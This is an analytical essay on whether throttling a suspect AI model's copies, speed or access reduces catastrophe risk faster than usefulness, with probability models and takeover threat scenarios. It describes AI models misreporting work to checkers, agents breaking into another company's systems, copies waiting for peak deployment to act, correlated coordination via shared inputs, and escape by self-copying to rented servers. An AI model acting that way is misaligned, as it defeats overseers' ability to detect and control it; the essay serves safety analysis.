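# Whether AI risk falls faster than usefulness when deployment is throttled

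## What throttling an AI model means, and what has to be compared

Throttling an AI model means limiting its deployment without switching it off, by running fewer copies, slowing them down or restricting their access. The option matters most for a suspect model, one that its developer has reason to think may pursue goals nobody gave it, though there is no proof. Switching a suspect model off should end the danger, provided no copy is running without the developer's knowledge, but it also ends the model's usefulness. Throttling leaves some of the danger and some of the usefulness, so whether it is a good trade depends on which falls faster as deployment is cut.

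A model of this kind is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can load them onto chips and run the model, which is called inference. Each running instance is a copy, and one file can support as many copies as there are chips to run them. A copy reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word. An agent is a copy that software runs in a loop with access to tools. The copy writes a command, a computer executes it and returns the result as text, and the copy then takes the next step. The loop can continue for hours.

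Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how heavily a company can come to rely on an AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* includes the company's caveat that lines of code almost certainly overstate the real gain. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, citing Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reports that by August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

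Suppose that a company this dependent finds transcripts in which its model misreported its work to the people checking it. Nobody can tell whether this is a quirk of training or a sign of something worse. This scenario is plausible. In November 2026, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relayed an Axios story, based on more than two dozen sources, about employees at both companies who distrust unreleased models and disagree over whether to fix them, keep them in-house or stop training.

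Shutting the model down would leave the imagined company's engineers to write by hand what the model had been writing under their direction and review. If the company also sells the model, its customers' products break, and some of those customers move to a competitor. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warned that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in certain industries, and that the problem grows as more users build on a model. They cited two early chatbots that were withdrawn, but Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, before anyone had come to depend on either.

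### The menu of partial cuts

The idea of a graded response comes largely from that 2023 paper, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. O'Brien and his co-authors adapted incident response from cybersecurity and grouped the actions a developer can take on a deployed model into five categories. The last column of the table below describes each category in terms of copies, speed and access.

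| Category | Examples | What it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking some users, or serving only a named list | Copies, since fewer people can start them |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts or calls per hour, on users, on applications | Copies and speed |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Shorter context windows, limits on autonomy, output filters | Partly access, partly the ability of each copy |
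| Use case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes applications, limits on tools | Access |
| Shutdown | Withdrawal from the market, powering off, destroying the model | Everything, if internal copies stop too |

Some restrictions fit this description only loosely. A shorter context window (the amount of text a copy can take into account at once) makes each copy weaker without slowing it down or reducing the number of copies. And a company that has withdrawn a model from the market may still be running thousands of copies internally, which may well have the deepest access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

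O'Brien and his co-authors were mostly concerned with misuse, and they listed deception and power-seeking by the model itself among the reasons a company might want a shutdown. Applying their frequency caps to a suspect model therefore extends their proposal beyond its main focus. The caps also work only where the developer controls access because, as they concede, the restrictions are largely unenforceable once the weights are public. The industry has adopted part of the idea. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models while they run, counts four vendors that offer some combination of rate limits, customer suspension, scheduled retirement of model versions and termination of the platform.

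### Copies, speed and access

The number of copies is the simplest of the three dials. Every copy takes up memory and processing time, so a developer can reduce the number at work by giving the model fewer chips or admitting fewer jobs to them. For outside customers, it can cap users or applications. Inside a laboratory, the natural unit to cap is the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload running a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job carries an identifier, which the software running the model checks with the central service. Once the service marks the job as terminated, the software generates nothing more for it. If the service fails, all requests fail. OpenAI built this system to stop particular jobs after an alert, and does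 not describe using it to hold the total number of jobs at a chosen level. But a company that can stop any job by its identifier can also reduce the total, for example by half.

Speed is the number of tokens a copy processes in a given time. An hourly cap is a crude way to lower it. O'Brien and his co-authors describe a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts it allows per hour. Early agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become usable, people adopt them widely, and some use them for political sabotage and industrial espionage. The company then restores the cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved. This case fits poorly with the expectation that value declines gradually as speed falls, because raising the cap made the agents both useful and dangerous, and restoring it would presumably undo both effects.

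A finer method would work inside the chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worked out with two Princeton colleagues how a GPU, the kind of processor that runs these models, could slow a language model on command. A GPU spends much of its effort moving numbers between memory and the circuits that multiply them, and the team looked for points on that route where a small hindrance would cost the model a lot of speed. They built no chip. They tried the hindrances in AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, set up to imitate Nvidia's A100. Four survived into the design:

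- a smaller L2 cache, the pool of fast memory that the whole chip shares;
- a longer delay in reaching that cache;
- a lower rate at which the cache responds;
- fewer simultaneous accesses to the small memory inside each core.

The main result is that cutting a resource to one eighth reduces performance by up to 80 percent. A reduction of 80 percent leaves one fifth of the original speed, so the work takes five times as long. A language model works in two phases: in prefill it reads the prompt, many tokens at once, and in decode it writes the answer, token by token. Cutting the cache to one eighth reduced prefill speed by 80 percent and decode speed by 3 percent. Making the delay eight times as long reduced decode speed by 80 percent and prefill speed by 3 percent. A developer that wanted the model to be slow at both reading and writing would have to apply two restrictions together.

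The design has advantages over a plain shutdown. Most ordinary GPU programs for graphics and scientific computing slowed far less than the language model did, whereas switching off cores slowed nearly everything. It also takes effect quickly. The slowest response the team measured settled after about 80,000 cycles, or some 57 microseconds at the A100's clock rate (the paper prints 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip). Ma and Forzani regard full-chip shutdown as the answer to a threat that is certain and severe, and throttling as the answer when a model's intent is unclear, as it is with a suspect model.

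The simulations, though, measured how fast a chip multiplies matrices, and the link between that speed and safety is an assumption. Ma and Forzani hold that risk rises with capability, and that capability is proportional to the quality of a model's output and to its throughput, the tokens it produces per unit of time. On this view, a throttled model either does the same work more slowly, which gives people time to investigate, or is replaced by a weaker, less dangerous one. Ma and Forzani did not test any of this. In support, they note that American export controls and the EU's AI Act already treat quantities of hardware as a proxy for danger, but this suggests little more than that regulators found the proxy workable.

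Research on a related problem gives some reason to doubt that risk falls faster than usefulness when deployment is throttled. *Small models, big threats* (2026) looks at the misuse of small models by people under existing limits on computing power. It argues that those limits still allow several campaigns of societal harm, and that tightening them would disrupt a good deal of ordinary business and academic work. To show this, it calculates how much synthetic imagery, text and cloned speech an attacker could produce with the computing power needed for one biomedical research example. Human misuse of small models is very different from a suspect model inside its developer's own systems, but wherever harm takes little computing power and useful work takes a lot, cutting computing power removes the useful work first.

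The third dial is access, meaning the tools, networks, data and permissions that a copy can use. A developer sets it through ordinary administrative decisions about which credentials an agent holds, which machines it can reach, and whether the code it writes can run. OpenAI restricted access in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then restored a narrower path for running code and reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI writes that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After a second pause, in September, training resumed on 1 October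 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

Ma and Forzani are sceptical of throttling an agent by limiting its permissions. They argue that an agent is useful only with broad privileges, which are the same privileges it could misuse. They also argue that each permission is either on or off, so a developer can't respond in proportion to how strongly it suspects the agent. The first objection is serious, but the second seems overstated, since a large deployment involves many separate permissions and a developer can withdraw a few of them and leave the rest.

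### Two curves and a test

The throttle level q is the share of full deployment still running, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). Usefulness U(q) is the value the deployment yields at level q, and risk R(q) is the probability of catastrophe at that level over a stated period, such as a year. The shape of the risk curve depends on what a dangerous plan would need to succeed.

The comparison depends on elasticity, an economics term for the percentage change in risk or usefulness when q changes by one percent. If usefulness has elasticity a and risk has elasticity b, cutting q by one percent lowers usefulness by about a% and risk by about b%. The ratio R/U therefore falls by about (b − a)%, so it falls only if risk has the higher elasticity. If the two elasticities are equal, the ratio doesn't change. If usefulness has the higher elasticity, each cut increases the company's risk per unit of value.

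Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's full deployment of an AI model is worth $100 million a year and carries a 4 percent annual chance of catastrophe. Usefulness has an elasticity of 0.5, because the company drops its least valuable jobs first, and risk has an elasticity of 2. Halving the deployment multiplies usefulness by 0.5 to the power 0.5, or about 0.71, and risk by 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The company keeps $71 million of value and its risk drops to 1 percent, so the risk per $100 million of value falls from 4 percentage points to 1.4. If risk instead has an elasticity of 0.2, halving the deployment costs the same $29 million, but the risk only drops to about 3.5 percent, and the risk per $100 million rises to 4.9 points. The dispute is over which of these two cases is closer to that of a real company.

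The test measures how efficiently throttling reduces risk, but choosing between throttling and shutdown also requires the absolute numbers, because the risk that remains may still be unacceptable. In the favourable case the company still faces a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage (a modest figure for the events people in this field worry about), the expected loss is $1 billion a year against $71 million of value. Running the model at half strength is then far better than running it at full strength, but far worse than not running it at all. The risk also accumulates. Four years at 1 percent add up to nearly the 4 percent risk of one year at full deployment, so a company that throttles and then relaxes may end up taking about the same total risk over a longer period. A cut that fails the test can still be worthwhile. In the unfavourable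 case, reducing the risk of a $100 billion loss by half a percentage point is worth about $500 million, many times the value given up.

A single q also hides differences between the dials. Half the copies at full speed and all the copies at half speed produce the same number of tokens in a day. The two are nearly interchangeable for a batch of overnight jobs, but not for an engineer waiting at a screen. Halving the speed would also hinder a dangerous plan that depends on acting before anyone can respond much more than halving the number of copies would. Access has no natural scale, so nobody can say what percentage of its access an agent loses when it loses the internet. For that dial, it is simpler to drop q and compare the two settings directly, asking whether the change reduces risk by a larger factor than it reduces usefulness.

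People disagree about whether throttling is likely to reduce risk faster than usefulness. The threshold argument is that a dangerous plan almost always fails below a critical mass of copies, speed or access, whereas value declines smoothly, so a cut can remove most of the danger and leave most of the value. The counterargument is that the residual deployment, whatever still runs after throttling, can be enough to cause a catastrophe on its own, which leaves a risk floor that only switching the model off removes.

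## Mathematical models of how risk changes with deployment

The threshold argument and the risk-floor argument are both claims about the shape of the risk curve R(q), and simple probability models show how much the effect of throttling depends on which claim is right. The four curves below illustrate which facts about a suspect model would make throttling work well or badly. Their numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the curves to a real deployment.

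All four models describe a company that runs N = 1,000 copies at full deployment. At throttle level q, it runs n = qN copies, so q = 0.25 means 250 copies. Each model covers one year, and the company throttles by running fewer copies unless the text mentions speed.

### Independent attempts

Suppose that any single copy could cause a catastrophe without help, and let p be the chance that a given copy does so during the year. If the copies act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, which makes the risk

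R = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

How much throttling reduces risk depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes. When np is small, R is approximately np, so halving the number of copies halves the risk. With p at 4 in 100,000, np is 0.04 at full deployment and the risk is 3.9 percent. Halving the copies lowers it to 2.0 percent. When np is large, catastrophe remains likely even with far fewer attempts. With p at 0.5 percent, np is 5 and the risk at full deployment is about 99 percent. Halving the copies lowers it only to about 92 percent, and the company would have to cut to about 138 copies to have an even chance of avoiding catastrophe.

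The elasticity of this curve is approximately np/(e^np − 1), which is close to 1 when np is small, only 0.03 when np is 5, and never above 1. When attempts are independent, throttling can therefore reduce risk at most in proportion to deployment, and it passes the test only if usefulness falls less than proportionally. With the usefulness elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier example, throttling passes as long as the risk at full deployment is below about 72 percent. A reasonable company would switch the model off well before risk got that high, so this curve mildly favours throttling wherever throttling is a realistic option.

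*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify deploying advanced AI, presents the formula as a naive model and rejects it, partly because developers can see failed attempts and react. The report considers an extreme policy in which the developer withdraws every copy as soon as it catches one competent attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. If attempts are independent, and each succeeds with probability u and gets caught with probability c, the chance that a success comes first is u/(u + c).

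The number of copies does not affect the ratio u/(u + c). It changes the risk only through the chance that some attempt succeeds or is caught within the year, which is 1 − (1 − u − c)^m for m attempts. Suppose an attempt succeeds 0.5 percent of the time (u), is caught 9.5 percent of the time (c), and otherwise fails unnoticed, so the ratio is 5 percent. If the full deployment makes 100 attempts a year, the risk is 5.0 percent, and halving the deployment to 50 attempts lowers it only to 4.97 percent. If the full deployment makes 10 attempts, halving it lowers the risk from 3.3 to 2.0 percent. A low overall risk therefore does not prove that cutting copies would lower it much further. The risk may be low because the company is good at catching attempts, in which case fewer copies would mostly delay the outcome.

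If copies all attempt something at the same moment, the developer has no time to react to the first failure. *Safety Cases* gives this as one reason AI systems might act together. The naive formula is correct again for simultaneous attempts if they succeed or fail independently.

### A plan that needs many copies at once

Now suppose that no copy can do it alone. The plan works only if at least k copies act together at some critical moment, and each copy takes part with probability r, independently of the others. The risk is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

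R = Σ C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j copies out of n.

Setting k = 10 and r = 0.5 percent illustrates the threshold argument. At full deployment, five copies take part on average, and the chance of ten or more taking part is 3.1 percent. At half deployment, the average is 2.5 and the chance of ten or more falls to 0.026 percent, about 120 times lower. The elasticity is nearly 6 at full deployment and rises towards 10 as the company cuts deployment further.

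How much a cut in deployment lowers risk depends on where the company starts. Suppose a plan needs k = 10 participants and each copy takes part with probability r = 2 percent. A full deployment of 1,000 copies supplies 20 participants on average, and the risk is 99.5 percent. The risk is still about 54 percent with 500 copies, then falls to around 3 percent with 250. The company knows neither k nor r, so it can't tell how far it would have to cut deployment to reach that steep drop.

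### A race against discovery

Some plans might succeed with any number of copies if nobody noticed for long enough. Let W be the amount of work that the plan requires, measured in hours of one copy running at normal speed, and let s be the actual speed as a multiple of normal. Then n copies finish in W/(ns) hours. Let h be the discovery hazard, which is the chance per hour that somebody uncovers the plan, given that nobody has yet. If h is constant, the plan stays hidden until it is finished with probability

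exp(−hW/(ns)).

A plan that needs 100,000 hours of work takes 1,000 copies of an AI 100 hours. If the plan has about a 0.7 percent chance of failing each hour, it succeeds half the time. With 500 copies it takes 200 hours, and the probability of success falls to 0.5 squared, or 0.25. With 100 copies it takes 1,000 hours and succeeds about once in a thousand tries. Halving either the number of copies or their speed doubles the time needed, which squares the probability of success whatever the other numbers are.

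Halving the deployment squares a plan's chance of success, which lowers a 90 percent chance to 81 percent and a 10 percent chance to 1 percent. Throttling therefore produces the largest proportional reduction for plans that would probably have failed anyway. The elasticity equals hW/(ns), which is less than 1 for any plan with more than about a 37 percent chance of success.

The effect of throttling also depends on how the plan might be discovered. If each copy involved adds its own chance of giving the plan away, the hazard is proportional to n. Halving the number of copies then doubles the time the plan takes but halves the hourly hazard, so n cancels out of the formula and the overall chance of discovery stays the same. Slowing the copies still raises that chance, because each copy is exposed for longer. If a monitor checks a fixed share of everything the copies do, speed cancels too,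 because the number of checks the plan must survive depends only on W. But human reviewers can usually read only a limited number of actions per hour. When the company halves its deployment, the same reviewers read twice the share of the output, so the hazard is constant and the original formula applies again.

Some data exist on human secrets where each participant adds to the risk of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses a hazard of 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance that one participant exposes the secret in a week and N is the number of participants. For small p this is roughly pN. On assumptions that favour the conspirators, Grimes calculated that a secret kept by 52,765 employees of public health bodies would have even odds of exposure after 171 weeks, and that one requiring 886,640 drug company employees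 would reach even odds after 11 weeks.

The value of p is uncertain even for people. Grimes's earlier paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three real cases: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a forensics scandal at the FBI. The estimates varied sixtyfold, from about 4 to 245 exposures per million participants per year. The comparison with AI is also loose, because people differ in their consciences and grudges, while copies of one model may all be equally unlikely to confess. Careless mistakes that leave a trace in a log are more likely than confessions to increase with the number of copies.

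A throttle also reduces risk less when it starts late. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes the formula for groups whose size changes by adding up the hazard over time before taking the exponential. The same method applies if a company halves the number of copies it runs when the plan is half finished. The first half takes 50 hours and the second takes 100, so the plan's overall chance of success is 35 percent, compared with 25 percent if the company had throttled from the start.

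### Adding a floor

Any of these curves can sit on top of a risk floor, for instance because one copy could do irreversible harm. Let f be the probability of catastrophe from the floor alone. If this danger is independent of the rest, the total for every q above zero is

R = f + (1 − f) × R₀(q),

where R₀ is whichever curve applies without the floor.

The table gives the one-year risk for each curve. For the race, the risk of catastrophe also depends on the chance that the model starts such a plan at all, which is set at 8 percent in the table.

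| Curve | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, np = 0.04 at full deployment | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Independent attempts, np = 5 at full deployment | 99.3% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| At least 10 copies together, r = 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.026% | 0.00007% | 0.00000001% |
| Race, constant hazard | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| Race, each copy adds its own hazard | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
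| At least 10 copies together, plus a 1% floor | 4.1% | 1.03% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Five of the six rows put risk at full deployment between 3 and 4.1 percent, so a company that knew its risk at full deployment would still not know which row it was in. In the bottom row, which combines both sides of the dispute, halving deployment removes three quarters of the risk, but cutting from half to a tenth removes almost no more and loses a good deal of value. If usefulness again has an elasticity of 0.5, risk per unit of value is lowest at slightly more than half deployment and rises with each further cut.

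The very small numbers in the third row are not trustworthy. The formula gives a risk of one in ten billion, but the chance that the formula is wrong is far larger.

### Copies that act alike

If the model is wrong, the most likely reason is that the copies do not act independently. If all the copies take part or none do, the plan that needs ten of them has a 0.5 percent chance of going ahead whether the company runs 1,000 copies or ten. At full deployment, that is lower than the 3.1 percent for independent copies. At half deployment, it is almost twenty times higher than the 0.026 percent for independent copies, because halving the number of copies has not reduced the risk. Correlation has a similar effect on attempts by single copies. If a thousand attempts must all succeed or all fail, they amount to one attempt, so the total risk is smaller but does not change as the company throttles.

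*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers the same two extremes in an evolutionary model. One AI lineage can contain a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour when its instances choose independently, but not when they all take the same action. Real deployments presumably fall between these extremes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper argues that AI systems drawn from a single model are a worse case, since they have more in common than people with a similar education do.

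Shared weights alone do not make the actions of a model's copies correlated. A language model usually generates text partly at random, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that agents following the same random policy remain independent. Their actions become correlated when they reason in similar ways from the same information.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, measured how strongly a shared input can correlate the decisions of separate calls to one model. They grouped four calls and asked each to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in a task. The group did best if about a third of its members took part. When each call's prompt contained its own random identifier, the groups performed about as well as independent random draws would. When all four prompts contained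 the same identifier, which was irrelevant to the task, 91 percent of the groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88 percent of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent choice.

The result is a problem for a threshold because the average participation rate stayed about the same. If four copies each join a third of the time, independently, all four will join in about 1 percent of groups. With 91 percent of groups unanimous and roughly the same average, all four must have joined in about a quarter of all groups. Telling the models to randomise independently helped only partly, leaving 61 and 69 percent of groups unanimous.

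The experiment used a harmless task and groups of four, and no model was trying to coordinate. The effect was also much weaker in GPT-6 Luna, where a shared identifier made a third of the groups unanimous. Still, the experiment shows that copies can make the same choice because of something they happened to read, without sending messages that anyone could intercept. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a related failure, in which reviewers approve a decision by majority while relying on the same faulty evidence. The group's failure rate rose from under 1 percent to between 82 and 99.6 percent. Changing only the models' labels made almost no difference, but giving the reviewers separate evidence cut the failure rate to 6.7 percent. The researchers programmed these faults, so the figures illustrate how a common cause affects the group's failure rate but provide little evidence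 of how often one occurs.

If every pair among m copies has correlation ρ, the copies carry as much information as m/[1 + ρ(m − 1)] independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, showed that this formula, taken from earlier work by Wu, is exact in a standard Gaussian model. He also measured a correlation of 0.719 between the errors that repeated runs of one model made when extracting information from the same documents. At that value, 1,000 copies count as 1.3903 independent ones and 500 copies count as 1.3897. Errors in reading a document are very different from decisions to join a dangerous plan, so 0.719 should not be used in a risk estimate. But if the correlation between such decisions were close to 0.719, halving the number of copies would hardly change how many independent chances a suspect model has.

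A single correlation figure may also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 different models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2 percent of the problems. A statistical model matched to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.6 percent. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and results for different models may not apply to copies of one model, but the gap suggests a shared cause of failure that pairwise comparisons do not reveal.

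For a plan that needs at least k copies, a shared cause sets a floor on the risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in a year that some common input sets off every copy. The risk then follows the bottom row of the table until the company runs fewer than ten copies, which is too few for the plan to work. The size of k therefore still matters under correlation, but the company has to run fewer than k copies, not just bring the expected number of participants below k.

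### How long the throttle lasts, and whether the model can wait

The table covers one year at each throttle level. This suits a company that throttles deployment while it investigates and will finish investigating within the year. For a company with a fixed amount of work that takes a year at full deployment, the table covers only part of the time needed at lower levels, because the same work takes two years at half deployment and ten years at a tenth.

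When risks are small, the total risk over the whole job is roughly R(q)/q, so throttling lowers it only if the elasticity of risk is above 1. Risk from independent attempts never meets that condition. A thousand copies running for one year make the same number of attempts as 500 copies running for two, and the total risk is 3.9 percent either way. For the plan that needs ten copies at once, the total risk over two years at half deployment is about 0.05 percent, far below the 3.1 percent at full deployment. In the race with a constant hazard, halving deployment leaves the total at about 4 percent, and deployment must be cut to a quarter to bring it down to 2 percent.

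If risk has a floor, throttling can be worse than not throttling. Suppose the throttled deployment carries a new 1 percent risk every year. Ten years at a tenth of full deployment then carry a total risk of nearly 10 percent, more than twice the risk of doing the same work in one year at full deployment. This assumes that the company learns nothing about the model in those ten years.

The formulas also treat the moment of an attempt as random, but a model that pursues its own goals might choose when to act. If it can recognise the period of highest deployment and wait for it, the risk depends on that peak rather than on the average level of deployment. Suppose that a company runs at half deployment for eleven months and then restores full deployment for the twelfth. If the critical moment for the ten-copy plan is equally likely to fall in any month, the risk for the year is about 0.29 percent.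 If the copies can recognise full deployment and wait for it, the risk is 3.1 percent, the same as with no throttling.

*Safety Cases* compares AI systems of this kind to citizens of a totalitarian state who pretend to support the government until a revolt has a chance. Waiting is also risky for the model, because the developer might find evidence against it, retrain it or replace it in the meantime. But a year without incidents under a throttle is still weak evidence that lifting the throttle is safe, since a harmless model and one waiting for a better opportunity would both behave well during that year.

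### A published formula: Effective Compute-at-Risk

Published attempts to put a number on the danger of a particular deployment are less common than general warnings. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, offered one for models that laboratories run internally. It borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, under which a bank needs more capital if its assets are riskier. Mehta's measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is a product of three factors:

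Effective Compute-at-Risk = compute × autonomy × reach.

Compute is the effective computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most agentic system in the industry, with unrestricted tools, long-running tasks and broad network access. Reach is the share of downstream systems and users that the model could affect if it were misaligned, on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most widely deployed model.

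Mehta works through the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it has broad tools and memory but can't deploy code without approval. Its reach is only 0.15, because about 400 researchers use it, though it also writes to a software pipeline that feeds production systems. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25. To allow for uncertainty, Mehta then uses the upper ends of the ranges, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, which gives 6.4 × 10^25. This puts the agent in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10^25, so the company has to suspend its access to the pipeline, isolate it further from the network and stop expanding its use. If the other numbers stayed the same, the agent would leave the tier once the upper estimate of its reach fell below about 0.2.

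Because the factors multiply, a very capable model in complete isolation scores close to zero. Its reach is almost zero, and no amount of compute offsets that. This is sound if the model stays isolated, since a system that can't affect anything can't do damage. But somebody can connect the model to another system in an afternoon, and its capability is then available immediately. Mehta therefore requires a new score whenever reach changes, and sets a small minimum on reach for any model above a capability threshold, so that a powerful model doesn't count as riskless just because it is currently isolated. This minimum serves the same purpose as the floor f, but it is based on a judgement about prudence rather than an estimate of what an isolated model could do, and Mehta doesn't propose a value for it.

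The formula is an incomplete guide to throttling because it leaves out the number of copies and their speed. Its compute term measures training compute, which does not change with how the company later runs the model. A company that cut from 1,000 copies to 100 would therefore have the same score unless the cut also reduced autonomy or reach. The score responds mainly to limits on access. It is proportional to each factor, with no threshold, so halving reach halves the score, and a restriction that halves both reach and autonomy cuts it to a quarter.

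The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also emphasizes access, listing it among three features of a deployment that matter for loss of control. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) objects to multiplying capability, autonomy and access in a single formula for all routes to catastrophe, because different routes depend on different factors. A person who misuses a model can do severe harm even if the model has little autonomy, yet multiplying by an autonomy near zero would make that risk look negligible. Mehta's minimum applies only to reach, so it wouldn't solve this problem. The objection is weaker for a suspect model acting on its own goals, which needs some autonomy by definition.

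### How little of this anyone has calibrated

Mehta describes the thresholds and tiers in the example as illustrative and reports no experiments, which is typical of these models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the obstacles to getting reliable numbers from current risk models. Modelers usually test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. This is difficult for AI because catastrophes have not happened, near misses are poorly recorded, and loss of control has no historical analogues.

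The paper also criticises two simplifications that the curves above share. Most models assume that their parameters are independent, which it calls "rarely justified", and most describe a fixed situation in which neither side adapts. The number of possible pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. The race against discovery has five parameters, counting the chance that the model starts a plan, and at least two of them may be correlated. A more capable model would probably need less work to finish the same plan and would also be harder to discover, so W and h would fall together. An estimate that varied them separately would miss the most important case, in which both are low.

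*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests whether a score for loss-of-control risk predicts failures in contained scenarios, including some where several AI systems cooperate to get past limits that none could easily overcome alone. The researchers staged the failures because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. A score that passes such a test might help a company decide which of two models to distrust more, but it would not provide the hourly chance of discovery inside that company or the number of copies a real plan would need.

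Jackson and colleagues suggest a more modest standard, under which two risk models that disagree about the expected damage are still useful if they agree about which intervention helps most. The curves here don't always meet it. When a plan must finish before it is discovered, halving the AI's speed lowers the chance of success at least as much as halving the number of copies, however discovery works. When a plan needs ten copies at the same moment, halving the number of copies cuts the risk by a factor of 120, while halving their speed may not reduce it at all. A company that doesn't know which kind of plan to fear therefore can't tell from the mathematics whether to reduce speed or copies first.

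## Arguments that a dangerous plan needs many copies, high speed or broad access

The plan that needed ten copies at once, in the mathematical models, is the threshold argument in its simplest form. The general version also covers speed and access, and it has five premises:

1. A plan that would cause a catastrophe needs some minimum of copies, speed or access, and almost always fails without it.
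2. Full deployment supplies that minimum, but a smaller deployment that is still worth running does not.
3. The copies that keep running cannot make up the shortfall themselves, for instance by taking over computers elsewhere.
4. The minimum stays roughly the same for as long as the throttle lasts.
5. Usefulness declines gradually as the company cuts.

If all five hold, the company can cut deployment to just below the minimum a dangerous plan needs, removing most of the danger while keeping much of the value.

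Writing about AI takeover is full of large numbers. Most of these writers wanted to convince sceptics that AI could overpower humanity at all, so they described forces that would clearly be large enough. Their numbers therefore don't show that a plan needs many copies or high speed, just as knowing that an army of a million can capture a small town doesn't show whether a thousand soldiers could.

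### Copies

The best-known estimate of the number of copies comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He took his inputs from his colleague Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing power advanced AI would need. Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training it takes about 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the computers that trained the model could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.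 Cotra's central assumptions would have produced a higher figure.

Karnofsky needed a number this large because his AIs are only about as capable as skilled people, whereas earlier writers mostly imagined a system far cleverer than any human. In his argument, the danger comes from the AIs' numbers and from the money and hardware that such a population could acquire.

Karnofsky's calculation makes a good case that hundreds of millions of hostile, coordinated, human-level AIs would be enough, but it doesn't show that a million, or even a thousand, would be too few. In an appendix, he rejects the premise that an AI couldn't regain the scale that throttling takes away. He considers a world that confines human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers, and thinks that a single AI could still break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and have them rent more. He suggests that this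 world might be more dangerous in some ways, since an escaped AI would face little competition for server space.

Treating his figure of 300 million copies as a minimum would also undermine the case for throttling. Anthropic's busiest internal platform had 30,000 agents at work in August 2026, one ten-thousandth of that number. If a catastrophe required hundreds of millions of copies, Anthropic would already be far below the threshold at full deployment, and there would be no danger for throttling to remove. The threshold argument is useful to a company only if the minimum lies between the number of copies it runs now and the smaller number it would accept running.

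A published critique of Karnofsky's scenario argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on very large numbers of AIs. It says that no manager knows how to organise hundreds of millions of new workers in the six months to two years before rivals catch up, and that research by that many AIs would soon get stuck waiting for trials, factories and regulators. But it accepts that a takeover is plausible anyway, because governments racing each other might build hardened, isolated AI research sites with their own power supply and staff who put national advantage first. These sites would give a hostile AI a safe base that it didn't have to acquire.

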